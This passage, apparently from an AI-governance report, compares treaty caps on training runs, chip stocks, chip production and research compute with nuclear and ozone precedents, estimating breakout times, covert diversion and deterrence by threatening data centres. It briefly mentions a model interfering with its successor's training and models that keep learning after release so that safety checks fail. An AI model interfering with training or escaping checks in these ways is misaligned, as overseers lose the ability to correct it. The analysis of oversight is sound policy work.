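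Inspectors would also find chips harder to count than silos, which have one purpose and are visible to satellites. A dispute like the one over mobile missiles could also arise, because a country that expected to develop an unusual kind of AI chip would have a reason to insist that the treaty cover only existing kinds.

### Nuclear tests: a limit on each explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for a run cap. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. They had not reached a larger agreement on strategic weapons in time for a summit in Moscow, and their leaders wanted the meeting to produce a result. The limit applied to each explosion but did not restrict the number of tests, and countries could keep more powerful warheads they had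 already built.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records that neither country ratified the treaty for many years, though both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit. They began negotiating better verification in November 1987 and finished in June 1990. The treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed.

Measurement was the main obstacle. Seismometers abroad could detect a large underground test, but scientists could not estimate its yield without knowing how well the local rock carried seismic waves. A tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.75 to the seismic magnitude, so an error of 0.3 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons could therefore look like one of 375. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought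 the officials had misjudged the rock under the main Soviet test site.

The two countries tackled the dispute with joint experiments in 1988, when each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits their success with leading to ratification. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, the new rules provided for seismic monitoring and measuring the shock wave close to the explosion.

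Counting FLOP poses a similar problem, since the two methods that Erben and colleagues compared differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. American and Chinese inspectors could follow the example of 1988 by calibrating their instruments on training runs of known size in each other's data centres. The years before 1990 are also mildly encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union professed to observe the limit for 14 years without an agreed way to measure yield. A run cap may likewise work despite some uncertainty if small violations bring little benefit.

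Training runs are harder to detect than nuclear tests. Foreign scientists knew when a large test had happened and argued only about its size. A training run sends no signal abroad, so inspectors might not know that it took place. It is also harder to define than an explosion, which is over in an instant.

Even so, negotiators needed a rule for several explosions at once. A 1976 companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions allowed a group of explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if observers could confirm that none exceeded 150. A cap on training runs would need a stricter rule, because developers can combine models trained separately.

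### Ozone-depleting chemicals: limits on production and consumption

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits production directly. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. Each country has a limit on what it produces and another on what it consumes. The treaty text, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, defines consumption as follows:

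**consumption = production + imports − exports**

This is the same quantity as "chips acquired" in the first identity. Limiting both production and consumption would help settle whose allowance each chip uses up. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan for a data centre in Texas would count towards Taiwan's production and American consumption. Neither country could avoid the treaty, even if the United States made no chips and Taiwan exported all of its own.

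The definition of production excludes recycled material, chemicals that approved technologies destroy, and chemicals that factories use up entirely in making others. UNEP's original text had no exemption for that last group, so the parties must have added it later. Chemicals inside finished products, such as refrigerators, do not count either. A chip treaty could not copy that exclusion, because inspectors would need to count the chips inside servers. Developing countries had an extra ten years to complete the phase-out, and a similar grace period might appeal to countries with few chips.

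The worldwide ban on producing one of these chemicals, CFC-11, took effect in 2010. In 2018, a team led by scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. Researchers later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had apparently kept using CFC-11 to make foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and global emissions fell sharply by 2019.

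Scientists could discover this production because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, where a few monitoring stations can measure it. Even so, the discovery took about six years, partly because old foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas and could have explained some of the emissions. Monitoring stations could not detect a secret chip factory this way, but advanced chips need some of the most complicated factories in the world, while small plants can make CFC-11. Manufacturers also found substitutes for CFCs, so most users lost little, whereas AI chips have no comparable substitute at present.

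### Fissile material: the dispute over existing stocks

Nuclear weapons require highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of both for weapons. Two years later, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a negotiating mandate that left open whether the treaty would cover material countries already had. The conference works by consensus, and the talks have stalled ever since. Pakistan, the main objector in recent years, argues that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's larger stock. Most of the established nuclear powers want the treaty to cover only future production.

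The United States and China could easily have the same argument about chips. A ban on production would leave the United States with a much larger stock than China, so China would have a reason to demand limits on existing chips too.

The chip dispute might be easier to settle, because chips don't last. The main isotope in weapons-grade plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years. Even if only 10% of chips leave service each year, half of today's stock will be gone in under seven years. A total ban on production would still preserve the ratio between the American and Chinese stocks, since both would shrink at the same rate. But if both countries were allowed the same number of new chips each year, the American lead would gradually disappear, provided that China could make or buy its share. Equal production of fissile material would take far longer to offset a lead.

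Negotiators on chips would also have a timing advantage if they acted soon. The largest nuclear powers made most of their material before talks on a ban began, but the world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that most of the chips countries would argue about in a few years have not yet been made.

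## How long each limit would hold against cheating and technical change

Inspectors who can detect a violation still have to detect it early enough. A limit is stable if the other parties can notice a breach and react before the violator gains much from it:

**time to detect a breach + time to respond < breakout time**

Breakout time is the time between a violator's decision to break a limit and its gaining the advantage the limit was meant to prevent. Other governments could respond by imposing economic sanctions, attacking the violator's data centres or rejoining the race. They also need time to accept their inspectors' findings and then choose a response.

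### From ten days to several years

A country already has the chips it needs to break a cap on training runs. It must obtain more to break a cap on national stocks, and it may have to build factories to break a cap on chip production.

| Limit | What the violator needs first | Breakout time | How soon a rival could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run cap | Nothing new | Ten days or more with 3 million H100-equivalents | Within days, if it has a similar stock |
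| Stock cap | Chips, buildings and power | 4 to 12 months for each large data centre | In about the same time, if it can get chips |
| Production cap, with spare factory capacity | More wafers, then data centres | About 4 months to the first extra chips, much longer to a big lead | In about the same time, if it also has spare capacity |
| Production cap, without spare capacity | New factories | Three years or more | Just as slowly |

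The ten-day figure comes from the second identity. At 40% utilisation, 3 million H100-equivalents perform 1.2 × 10^21 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 830,000 seconds, or about ten days. The same run would take 96 days with 300,000 chips and three days with 10 million. A run cap therefore becomes less stable as the legal stock grows.

Ten days is close to a minimum because every chip in the country would have to work on the same model, and customers would notice that their AI services had stopped. A secret attempt might use a tenth of the chips and take 96 days. The violator would also need training data and a tested design, but it could prepare both in legal runs below the cap.

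A rival could catch up just as fast. Suppose two countries have 3 million H100-equivalents each and one breaks the cap on training runs. If the other detects the run on the fourth day and starts its own on the sixth, the violator finishes six days ahead. That lead hardly matters if a new model takes months to change anything, but it could be disastrous if the model can greatly improve itself within a week.

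Locks built into the chips could slow a rival's response to cheating. Aarne and Petrie discuss agreements that use such locks in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). A country that had secretly learned to disable the locks could start at once, while its rival would still have to work out how to unlock its own chips. But if inspectors learned of violations almost immediately, the violator would have to achieve something decisive quickly, perhaps within hours.

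A stock cap gives inspectors more time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and that the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. A gigawatt can power roughly a million H100s. A country with 10 million H100s would need five such sites to increase its computing power by half, and all five would be visible to satellites during construction.

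Finke also uses the four months to decide how much notice a country should give before leaving a treaty. If an outsider bought enough chips to match the members and began building, a member that gave four months' notice could leave before the outsider finished. This notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements.

Diverting chips in secret threatens a stock cap more than building in the open does. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, reports a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. If the world has 55 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, that would be 275,000, enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 105 days. The co-author estimates a risk of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the members of Plan A's agreement,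 or comes close enough to force them to act.

The speed of breakout under a production cap depends on whether existing factories have spare capacity. If they do, new wafers become finished chips in about 16 weeks, or half that if the logic dies are already in storage. New factories take much longer. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, and one of its advanced packaging plants in Taiwan took from 2020 to 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today and probably for some years.

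Extra production also takes time to matter, because the new chips have to add up to a large share of the existing stock. A country with 10 million H100-equivalents that secretly made 2 million more a year than it was allowed would need two and a half years to add 50% to that stock.

### Why a run cap gets less stable every year

The time available to respond to cheating can shrink even while nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both stop improving their AI but keep accumulating chips, much as they could under a run cap. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumes work, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped, because about 80% of its progress had come from the leader's discoveries and it has less and less left to copy.

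In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the relation is:

**catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u***

*u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, the follower needs twice as long as the original lead to catch up. If the follower copies almost nothing, it needs about as long as the original lead.

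In the full model, compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating after a year of compliance catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months, even though neither country's AI models changed while both complied. Detecting violations within ten months would therefore be adequate when the treaty began but too slow a year later.

Gan then asks how long both countries would pay for enough inspection to deter cheating. As the time to respond shrinks, inspections must become more frequent, until they cost more than the agreement is worth to the parties. With the example's numbers, that happens after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it never starts. These dates are not forecasts, because the costs and benefits are invented, but the finding that higher inspection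 costs shorten the agreement doesn't depend on the numbers chosen.

The example also shows how little protection deterrence can provide. Complying is worth 2.5 to each country, getting away with cheating is worth 3.2, and being caught leads to a race worth 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught in time therefore makes cheating no better than complying (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5), but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even with as much inspection as the parties were willing to pay for, a violation at the start would still succeed about half the time. That failure rate might be tolerable in a trade agreement, but not in one meant to prevent a catastrophe.

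Gan's window shrinks because compute grows. Under a stock freeze, a follower would need as long to catch up in the fifth year as in the first, provided that nobody improved their algorithms in secret. A production freeze would only slow the shrinking. In the earlier example, country A's stock of 10 million would grow by 80% in the first year of a production freeze but by less than 10% in the tenth.

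Parity ceilings make cheating harder to deter. If a follower six months behind the leader has as much computing power, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection.

### What happens if the agreement collapses

Under a cap on training runs, developers can keep buying chips, even though they aren't allowed to use them to train larger models. If the cap ends, they can suddenly use all of those chips for larger training runs. This is called *compute overhang*. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the idea to Plan A, which would restrain software while the world built far more chips.

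In Plan A's scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. If the agreement failed in 2033, the explosion would be 5^2 = 25 times as fast as in 2030. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would be 5^4 = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

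Plan A's supplement on the decline of the deal estimates a 50% chance that a slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. If the risk were constant, it would be nearly 7% a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that overhang is a problem. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that a renewed race might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute, and that the data centres built after the deal should therefore be destroyed if it fails.

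The overhang depends on which quantity the agreement limits. Suppose country A starts with 10 million H100-equivalents and the agreement lasts three years. Without a limit on chips, A's stock doubles every year. Under a production freeze, A adds 8 million a year and loses 9% of its stock to breakdowns. Under a stock freeze, A replaces the chips that break. The last column also assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year.

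| Limit during the three years | A's stock at the end | Change in computing power | Change including better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run cap only | 80 million | 8× | 216× |
| Production freeze | 29 million | 2.9× | 79× |
| Stock freeze | 10 million | None | 27× |
| Ban on new AI chips | 7.5 million | 0.75× | 20× |

The differences in the last column are probably too small, because stricter limits on chips should also slow research. But even a ban on new chips would leave a large jump if research continued freely.

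The 9% figure comes from a Meta study cited in a SpaceDaily report on how long AI chips last. Critics in the report say a chip realistically lasts two or three years, while Nvidia defends the industry's estimate of four to six. Under a production ban, owners would probably keep functioning chips in use for longer than either side assumes.

One drawback of a production ban is that the industry might take years to restart. No country has shut down a modern AI chip industry and reopened it, so the delay is hard to estimate. Factories that make phone and computer chips would stay open, but specialised suppliers of packaging and high-bandwidth memory could close, as makers of naval guns did after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Skilled workers would find other jobs.

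A slow restart would be a loss if researchers had made AI safe and people wanted its benefits, but an advantage if the agreement had collapsed, because neither side could quickly add to its stock of chips. Both sides could still race for the first few months with the chips they already had. The delay would also favour whichever country had kept more of its factories and engineers busy with other chips.

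### Where the effort goes instead

Each limit leaves developers with other ways to improve their AI.

| Limit | What remains unrestricted | Where developers would put their effort |
|---|---|---|
| Run cap | The number of chips, experiments and the use of finished models | Better algorithms, more computation per answer, and reinforcement learning if it doesn't count |
| Stock cap | The size of each run and any quality of a chip that the count ignores | Chips with better memory and links, and a larger share of chips for research |
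| Production cap | The use and lifespan of existing chips | Keeping old chips running, and new designs that fall outside the definition of an AI chip |

The shift to algorithms is the most serious because it weakens all three limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the report that contains MIRI's draft treaty, would back up the treaty's research ban with interviews and whistleblowers. The ban would also cover work that makes the treaty harder to verify.

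Better algorithms also make hidden chips more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first as dangerous training needs less compute. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, can do a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, such a site could train it after 3.2 years if better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, or after 1.9 years if they cut it to a sixth.

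If inspectors could track every new chip, they would only have to search for hidden ones at the start, because no more could disappear. But if 9% of the chips they missed broke down and algorithms improved threefold each year, the hidden stock would still become 2.7 times as useful every year.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that it is better for AI to improve through more chips than through better algorithms, because governments can guard chips, while algorithms leak to covert projects. Plentiful chips would also let developers choose safer methods that need more compute, such as models that reason in readable text.

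Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop building chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through software. Its essay concedes that software leaks more easily and that more compute may make AI safer. Its main argument is that governments that started with few chips could easily build more later, whereas cutting a large stock would mean destroying valuable data centres and factories.

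Commenters on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that presents Plan A, raised the same issue. One proposed a variant that would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithmic progress continue, though more slowly as a result, and guessed that this could add 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another pointed out that an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms would have a much greater effect in Plan A's world, because so many chips would be available to run the improved algorithms.

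Forethought's case seems stronger if the agreement is likely to break down, as the plan's own 50% estimate suggests. If the agreement held, the extra chips might be worth having. Uncertainty about whether it would hold favours the choice that is easier to reverse.

### Why the leader or the laggard might leave

The main argument against any deal for the leading country is that it would give up its lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead over China to gain time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up the lead, but they consider the race more dangerous. They also think the lead is small, because if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

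Concessions to one side can drive the other away. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract China by giving it algorithms and time to catch up, and that these same concessions would make the plan unacceptable to Washington. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

The choice of limit changes this bargain. Suppose again that country A has 10 million H100-equivalents and country B has 1 million. An equal cap of 10^27 FLOP per training run lets B train models as large as A's, which is B's best reason to stay. B's best reason to refuse is that A could do a forbidden run of twice that size in six days, while B would need 58. A can treat this advantage as insurance and keep earning money from its chips. A's strongest reason to leave is that it can't use its extra chips to train a larger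 model than B's while the cap holds.

A stock freeze reverses several of these incentives. A would keep its tenfold lead, and B would gain only if that lead would otherwise have grown. B could reasonably object that it was promising to stay behind permanently. A could reply that it was giving up more growth, because its companies had the money and suppliers to expand faster. B would also gain more from cheating, because the same number of hidden chips would increase its smaller stock by a larger percentage.

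If both countries may produce the same number of chips, A's lead shrinks every year. A then has a growing reason to leave the agreement before its lead disappears, while B has a reason to wait. Under a production freeze, A's lead grows instead, so B has a reason to leave early.

In Gan's model, such imbalances shorten an agreement. If each country expects half the control over AI after a race, cooperation lasts 18.9 months. If the leader expects 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts 10.8 months. At 60%, it lasts 2.9 months.

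Other countries could also undermine an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US and China halted without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest country would probably overtake them within a couple of years. Of the three limits, a cap on chip production would slow these other countries most, because they would have few chips of their own and nowhere to buy more.

Fear of AI gives everyone a reason to stay in the agreement, but it can also make a threat to race in response to a violation less believable. In a version of Gan's model where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather do nothing than race after a violation, and the follower knows this, so the threat no longer deters it. After about six months, safety research has made a race less deadly and the threat becomes believable again, but the shrinking window ends the agreement after 10.4 months.

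### Data centres as hostages

A country could instead threaten to destroy the violator's chips. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes the argument that governments will sabotage any rival that seems close to superintelligence. If so, nobody can build it alone, and development can proceed only on terms the major powers at least tacitly accept. Large, visible data centres would then deter cheating because they are easy to attack.

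AI Futures Project's Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which places each country's new data centres within its rival's reach. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by the plan's co-author, explains why distance matters. If the data centres were far from the rival, the two sides might fight over them, or the rival might decide that an attack was not worth it. If they were nearby, the owner could not defend them and would destroy its own chips as it left. Both sides would then fall back on smaller stocks of chips in storage, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

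Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Fear of losing its own data centres in return would discourage a country from destroying its rival's, just as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and much of their robot industry, which by then would be most of the physical economy.

China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Of the stocks in storage, the United States has 80% and China has 8%. If China carried out the threat, it would go from more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much.

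Vulnerable data centres could also make an attack more likely. Forethought describes how a cheating country might prepare to strike its rival's data centres as soon as the rival discovered the violation. A government that feared this would be tempted to strike first. False alarms add to the danger, since the monitoring methods tested so far sometimes mistake permitted work for training. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes the stalemate in detail but has no procedures for making decisions. Hidden chips would survive an attack on the declared ones, so the threat of attack works best against violations that inspectors could already see.

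Inspectors can have declared chips switched off, so destroying the chips would be necessary only if the violator expelled the inspectors and defended the site. By then a government might have only days to act, or less if the overhang is large. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat of destruction more believable, but it would contradict the principle Trump and Xi accepted in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

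## Proposals that combine limits or choose another unit

The most detailed proposals combine several limits, because a cap on one quantity leaves developers free to expand the others. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 caps only training runs, but it needs rules on chips, factories and research to make that cap work. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, caps much less and relies on watching chips and publishing research. In November 2026, American researchers proposed two other units: the share of a company's computing power that goes into improving AI, and pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text.

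### Why MIRI's run cap needs other rules

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have little effect unless inspectors could tell what chips were doing. For now, inspectors would have to be on site to do this, so Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, but many would have to move them. Governments could buy chips from owners who preferred to sell, and would also buy broken chips to prevent secret repairs.

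Inspectors can only monitor chips that governments have found. Scher and colleagues argue against tracking only new chips, even though new production soon outweighs the existing stock, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also wouldn't rely on owners to report their chips, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. Once existing chips have been found, tracking production keeps new ones from going unmonitored.

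The ban on research stops better algorithms from making the cap obsolete. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the monitoring threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years, and eventually home computers would be dangerous. Progress can also jump with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. They think a research ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

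The design also assumes that nobody has trained a dangerous model before the agreement starts. If a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe or do much of AI research by itself, governments would also have to control inference, which would require much more intrusive inspection. This assumption looks weaker than it did in November 2025, given METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research.

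A technical body would test new models to find out what a given amount of training compute can achieve. It could then change the thresholds, unless an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, vetoed the change.

### MIRI's timetable

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could break the cap soonest:

| Clusters larger than | Deadline for monitoring | Time such a cluster needs to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed |
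|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

Each deadline comes just before a cluster of the size in the first column could finish a forbidden run, so larger clusters in the same group could finish one before their deadline. A cluster with 9,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation, a week before its deadline. Scher and colleagues partly address this gap by asking governments to locate every cluster above 1,000 H100s before the agreement takes effect.

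The diplomacy would take much longer. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, which they offer as one possible path and not as a recommendation:

1. The two governments make a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems every year, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the limits and test inspection methods on each other.
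4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on safety, and governments prepare for unemployment and other disruption.
6. The world builds superintelligence under common supervision.

In September 2026, the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. The channel covers a small part of stage two, but neither government has promised to announce its training runs.

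A country could leave with 12 months' notice, three times what Finke suggests, but it would first have to disable or hand over its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

MIRI designed the agreement for rival states, and its reliance on in-person inspection suits governments that don't trust each other. The main problem is that a treaty that paused training would probably mean shutting down data centres until better inspection tools are ready, as David (in Somerville) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026).

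### Plan A: watched chips and published research

In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI companies in several countries improve their models quickly in the early 2030s. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, they pause in the middle of the decade, when the models are as capable as human geniuses, and spend the pause on alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend). They then put millions of these AIs to work.

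| Quantity | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Regulators judge the risk, and governments settle disputes |
| Stock of chips | Monitored in clusters above 16 H100s | Monitored while it grows enormously |
| Chip production | Monitored | Monitored |
| Research on better algorithms | Banned | Published |

Plan A limits some uses of chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists the plan's caps on running AI models for the public, which are tighter when users get more privacy. Worldwide, services that keep no record of what users type could use 100,000 H100-equivalents. Services with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee of privacy could use another 100 million, and those with no guarantee could use 100 billion.

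Plan A's most unusual requirement is that companies publish all their AI research. This partly replaces a limit on research because publication removes much of the profit. In an invented example, an experiment costs $100 million and the result would earn its owner $300 million if it stayed secret. If ten companies can use the result at once and share the earnings equally, the company that paid for the experiment gets $30 million back and loses $70 million. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* applies the same reasoning to a domestic rule. American companies would publish the code and results of their safety research, so they would gain nothing by disguising other research as safety work.

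Publication would also let outsiders notice a dangerous method early. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds signs in 2031 that a model could keep learning after release. Researchers elsewhere see the result and object, because safety checks assume that a model stays the same after testing. The Chinese and American leaders argue about the method, then both ban it.

Profit is only one reason to do research, though. A government seeking an advantage over its rival might pay for experiments that no company would. Under Plan A, covert projects could also use every published method, as backslashN pointed out after Anthropic's disclosure. MIRI's ban avoids that problem, but inspectors would struggle to prove that nobody was doing the research.

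### Would both governments accept Plan A?

AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, and its authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, according to Friedman. Friedman thinks the authors expect China's leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. But the leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international system that exposed their research and restricted their military.

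Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out its side of the plan. An American president would have to take command of private companies and data centres about as quickly as China could, despite Congress, the courts and the states. China would have to accept independent audits and truthful disclosure of work connected to its military. The plan's own review lists important verification work as not started or behind schedule, yet in the scenario, inspection grows from early prototypes to covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power in roughly three years. Plan A would also put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and the Canadian and Mongolian governments would have their own demands.

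In the episode about continual learning, the two leaders threaten each other until one gives way, which illustrates the lack of decision procedures that *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises. Before signing, both governments would want to know how disputes would end. An attack on data centres would also be harder to justify than a response to nuclear missiles, because radar can confirm a launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a rival's AI had become dangerous.

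One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author thought that public research and vulnerable data centres would improve on the present situation even without one. This is a fair defence of the plan as a goal, but it doesn't answer the point about signing. A fixed limit such as MIRI's is better in that respect because it settles most cases in advance, so leaders have less to argue about.

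The critic also questioned whether China would want a deal. American models may be only about eight months ahead, and China leads in many other industries, including batteries and industrial robots. The author accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, but added that the United States would then have more reason to. A weakness of this reply is that both countries must want the agreement at the same time.

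The critic's last main concern is privacy. Under the caps above, fully private services would get one millionth as much computing power as services without such privacy, at a time when most business and politics might depend on AI. The author answered that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without its ban on releasing new advanced models for anyone to download.

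A commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post thought that a government convinced of the danger would simply take over the AI companies, which is more than Plan A asks of the American government. Friedman, by contrast, expects that government to do less than the plan asks.

Friedman would begin with narrow promises that either side could reverse, such as notifications, crisis hotlines and inspections of declared civilian clusters. These resemble the early stages of MIRI's timetable. Neither MIRI nor Friedman has shown how governments would move from these steps to a halt, but the steps would at least test whether the two countries can inspect each other.

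### Capping the share of compute used for research

A government could limit the fraction of a company's computing power used to improve AI, without limiting the total. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training material. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

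A cap on research compute covers failed experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, all of which cause problems for a cap on training runs. It also slows algorithmic progress. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if governments only delay training runs, companies will keep discovering better methods and save them up. Progress would then jump when the runs resumed, and a rival could steal the unused methods in the meantime. A cap on research compute reduces this stockpile. It also costs the company relatively little, because the company can use the freed chips to serve paying customers.

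The cap allows more computing power for research as the company grows. If a company's total computing power grew 3.3× a year, like the world's stock, then after about 15 months 15% of it would equal 66% of today's total. Research would still have much less computing power than it would without the cap, but a regulator who wanted to stop that amount from growing would have to keep lowering the percentage.

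To check compliance, each company would log every job's hours of chip time, who ran it and, depending on the type of job, which model or data it used. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as outside capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the figures.

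Sorting the jobs is the hard part because much research improves both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capability at all as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer overcounting to undercounting. They treat work that needs little computation as negligible, which keeps the audit manageable. But ideas tested on a few chips would then be exempt from the cap, so it would slow algorithmic progress without stopping it.

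Dean and Larsen don't think their basic audit would work against a company determined to cheat, which might rent chips elsewhere or label research as something harmless. With extra checks, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 15% for research could really be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allows. That would weaken the cap but probably not defeat it. However, if the company had 2 million H100-equivalents (an invented figure), the unreported 6% could complete a training run of nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the audit could not enforce a cap on training runs.

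This unit looks workable among companies under one government. Auditors could read internal records, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and courts could punish false reports. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety plans that California already requires and then moving to disclosures that carry legal liability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. IFP would have companies move resources out of automated AI research only after that research passed a threshold for severe risk.

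AI Futures Project's stricter version would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. The requirement would start when AI can do all of a company's programming. An alternative would limit companies to using models at least nine months old to help with AI research, which would delay when a model could interfere with its successor's training.

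The US lead over China limits how long a domestic cap of either kind can last. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Dean and Larsen expect a 15% cap to cause a delay of about the same length, though a slowdown would use up the lead more gradually than a complete stop.

Limiting rival states to the same percentage of their compute for capabilities research would preserve the gap between them. If country A had 10 million H100-equivalents and country B had 1 million, a 15% cap would allow them 1.5 million and 150,000 for research. The cap would also have to apply to each company rather than to a country's total. Suppose AI developers hold a quarter of a country's chips and spend 66% of them on capabilities research. That research uses 16.5% of the national stock, so a national cap of 15% would barely reduce it.

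Inspection would be even harder, because foreign auditors would have to read a rival's research records and be sure that no chips were missing from the log. AI Futures Project expects that an international version would need new hardware, such as monitors on network cables, and that each country might have to shut down most of its chips if they had not been prepared. It suggests modifying chips in advance so that they can run models but not train them. Rival states would therefore need a system for tracking chips before they could add a share cap.

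### Capping pre-training loss

A limit on pre-training loss would restrict the result of training instead of the computation that goes into it. *Loss* is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

**loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)**

A lower loss is better. At a loss of 0.99, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%, and at 0.70 it gives 50%. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

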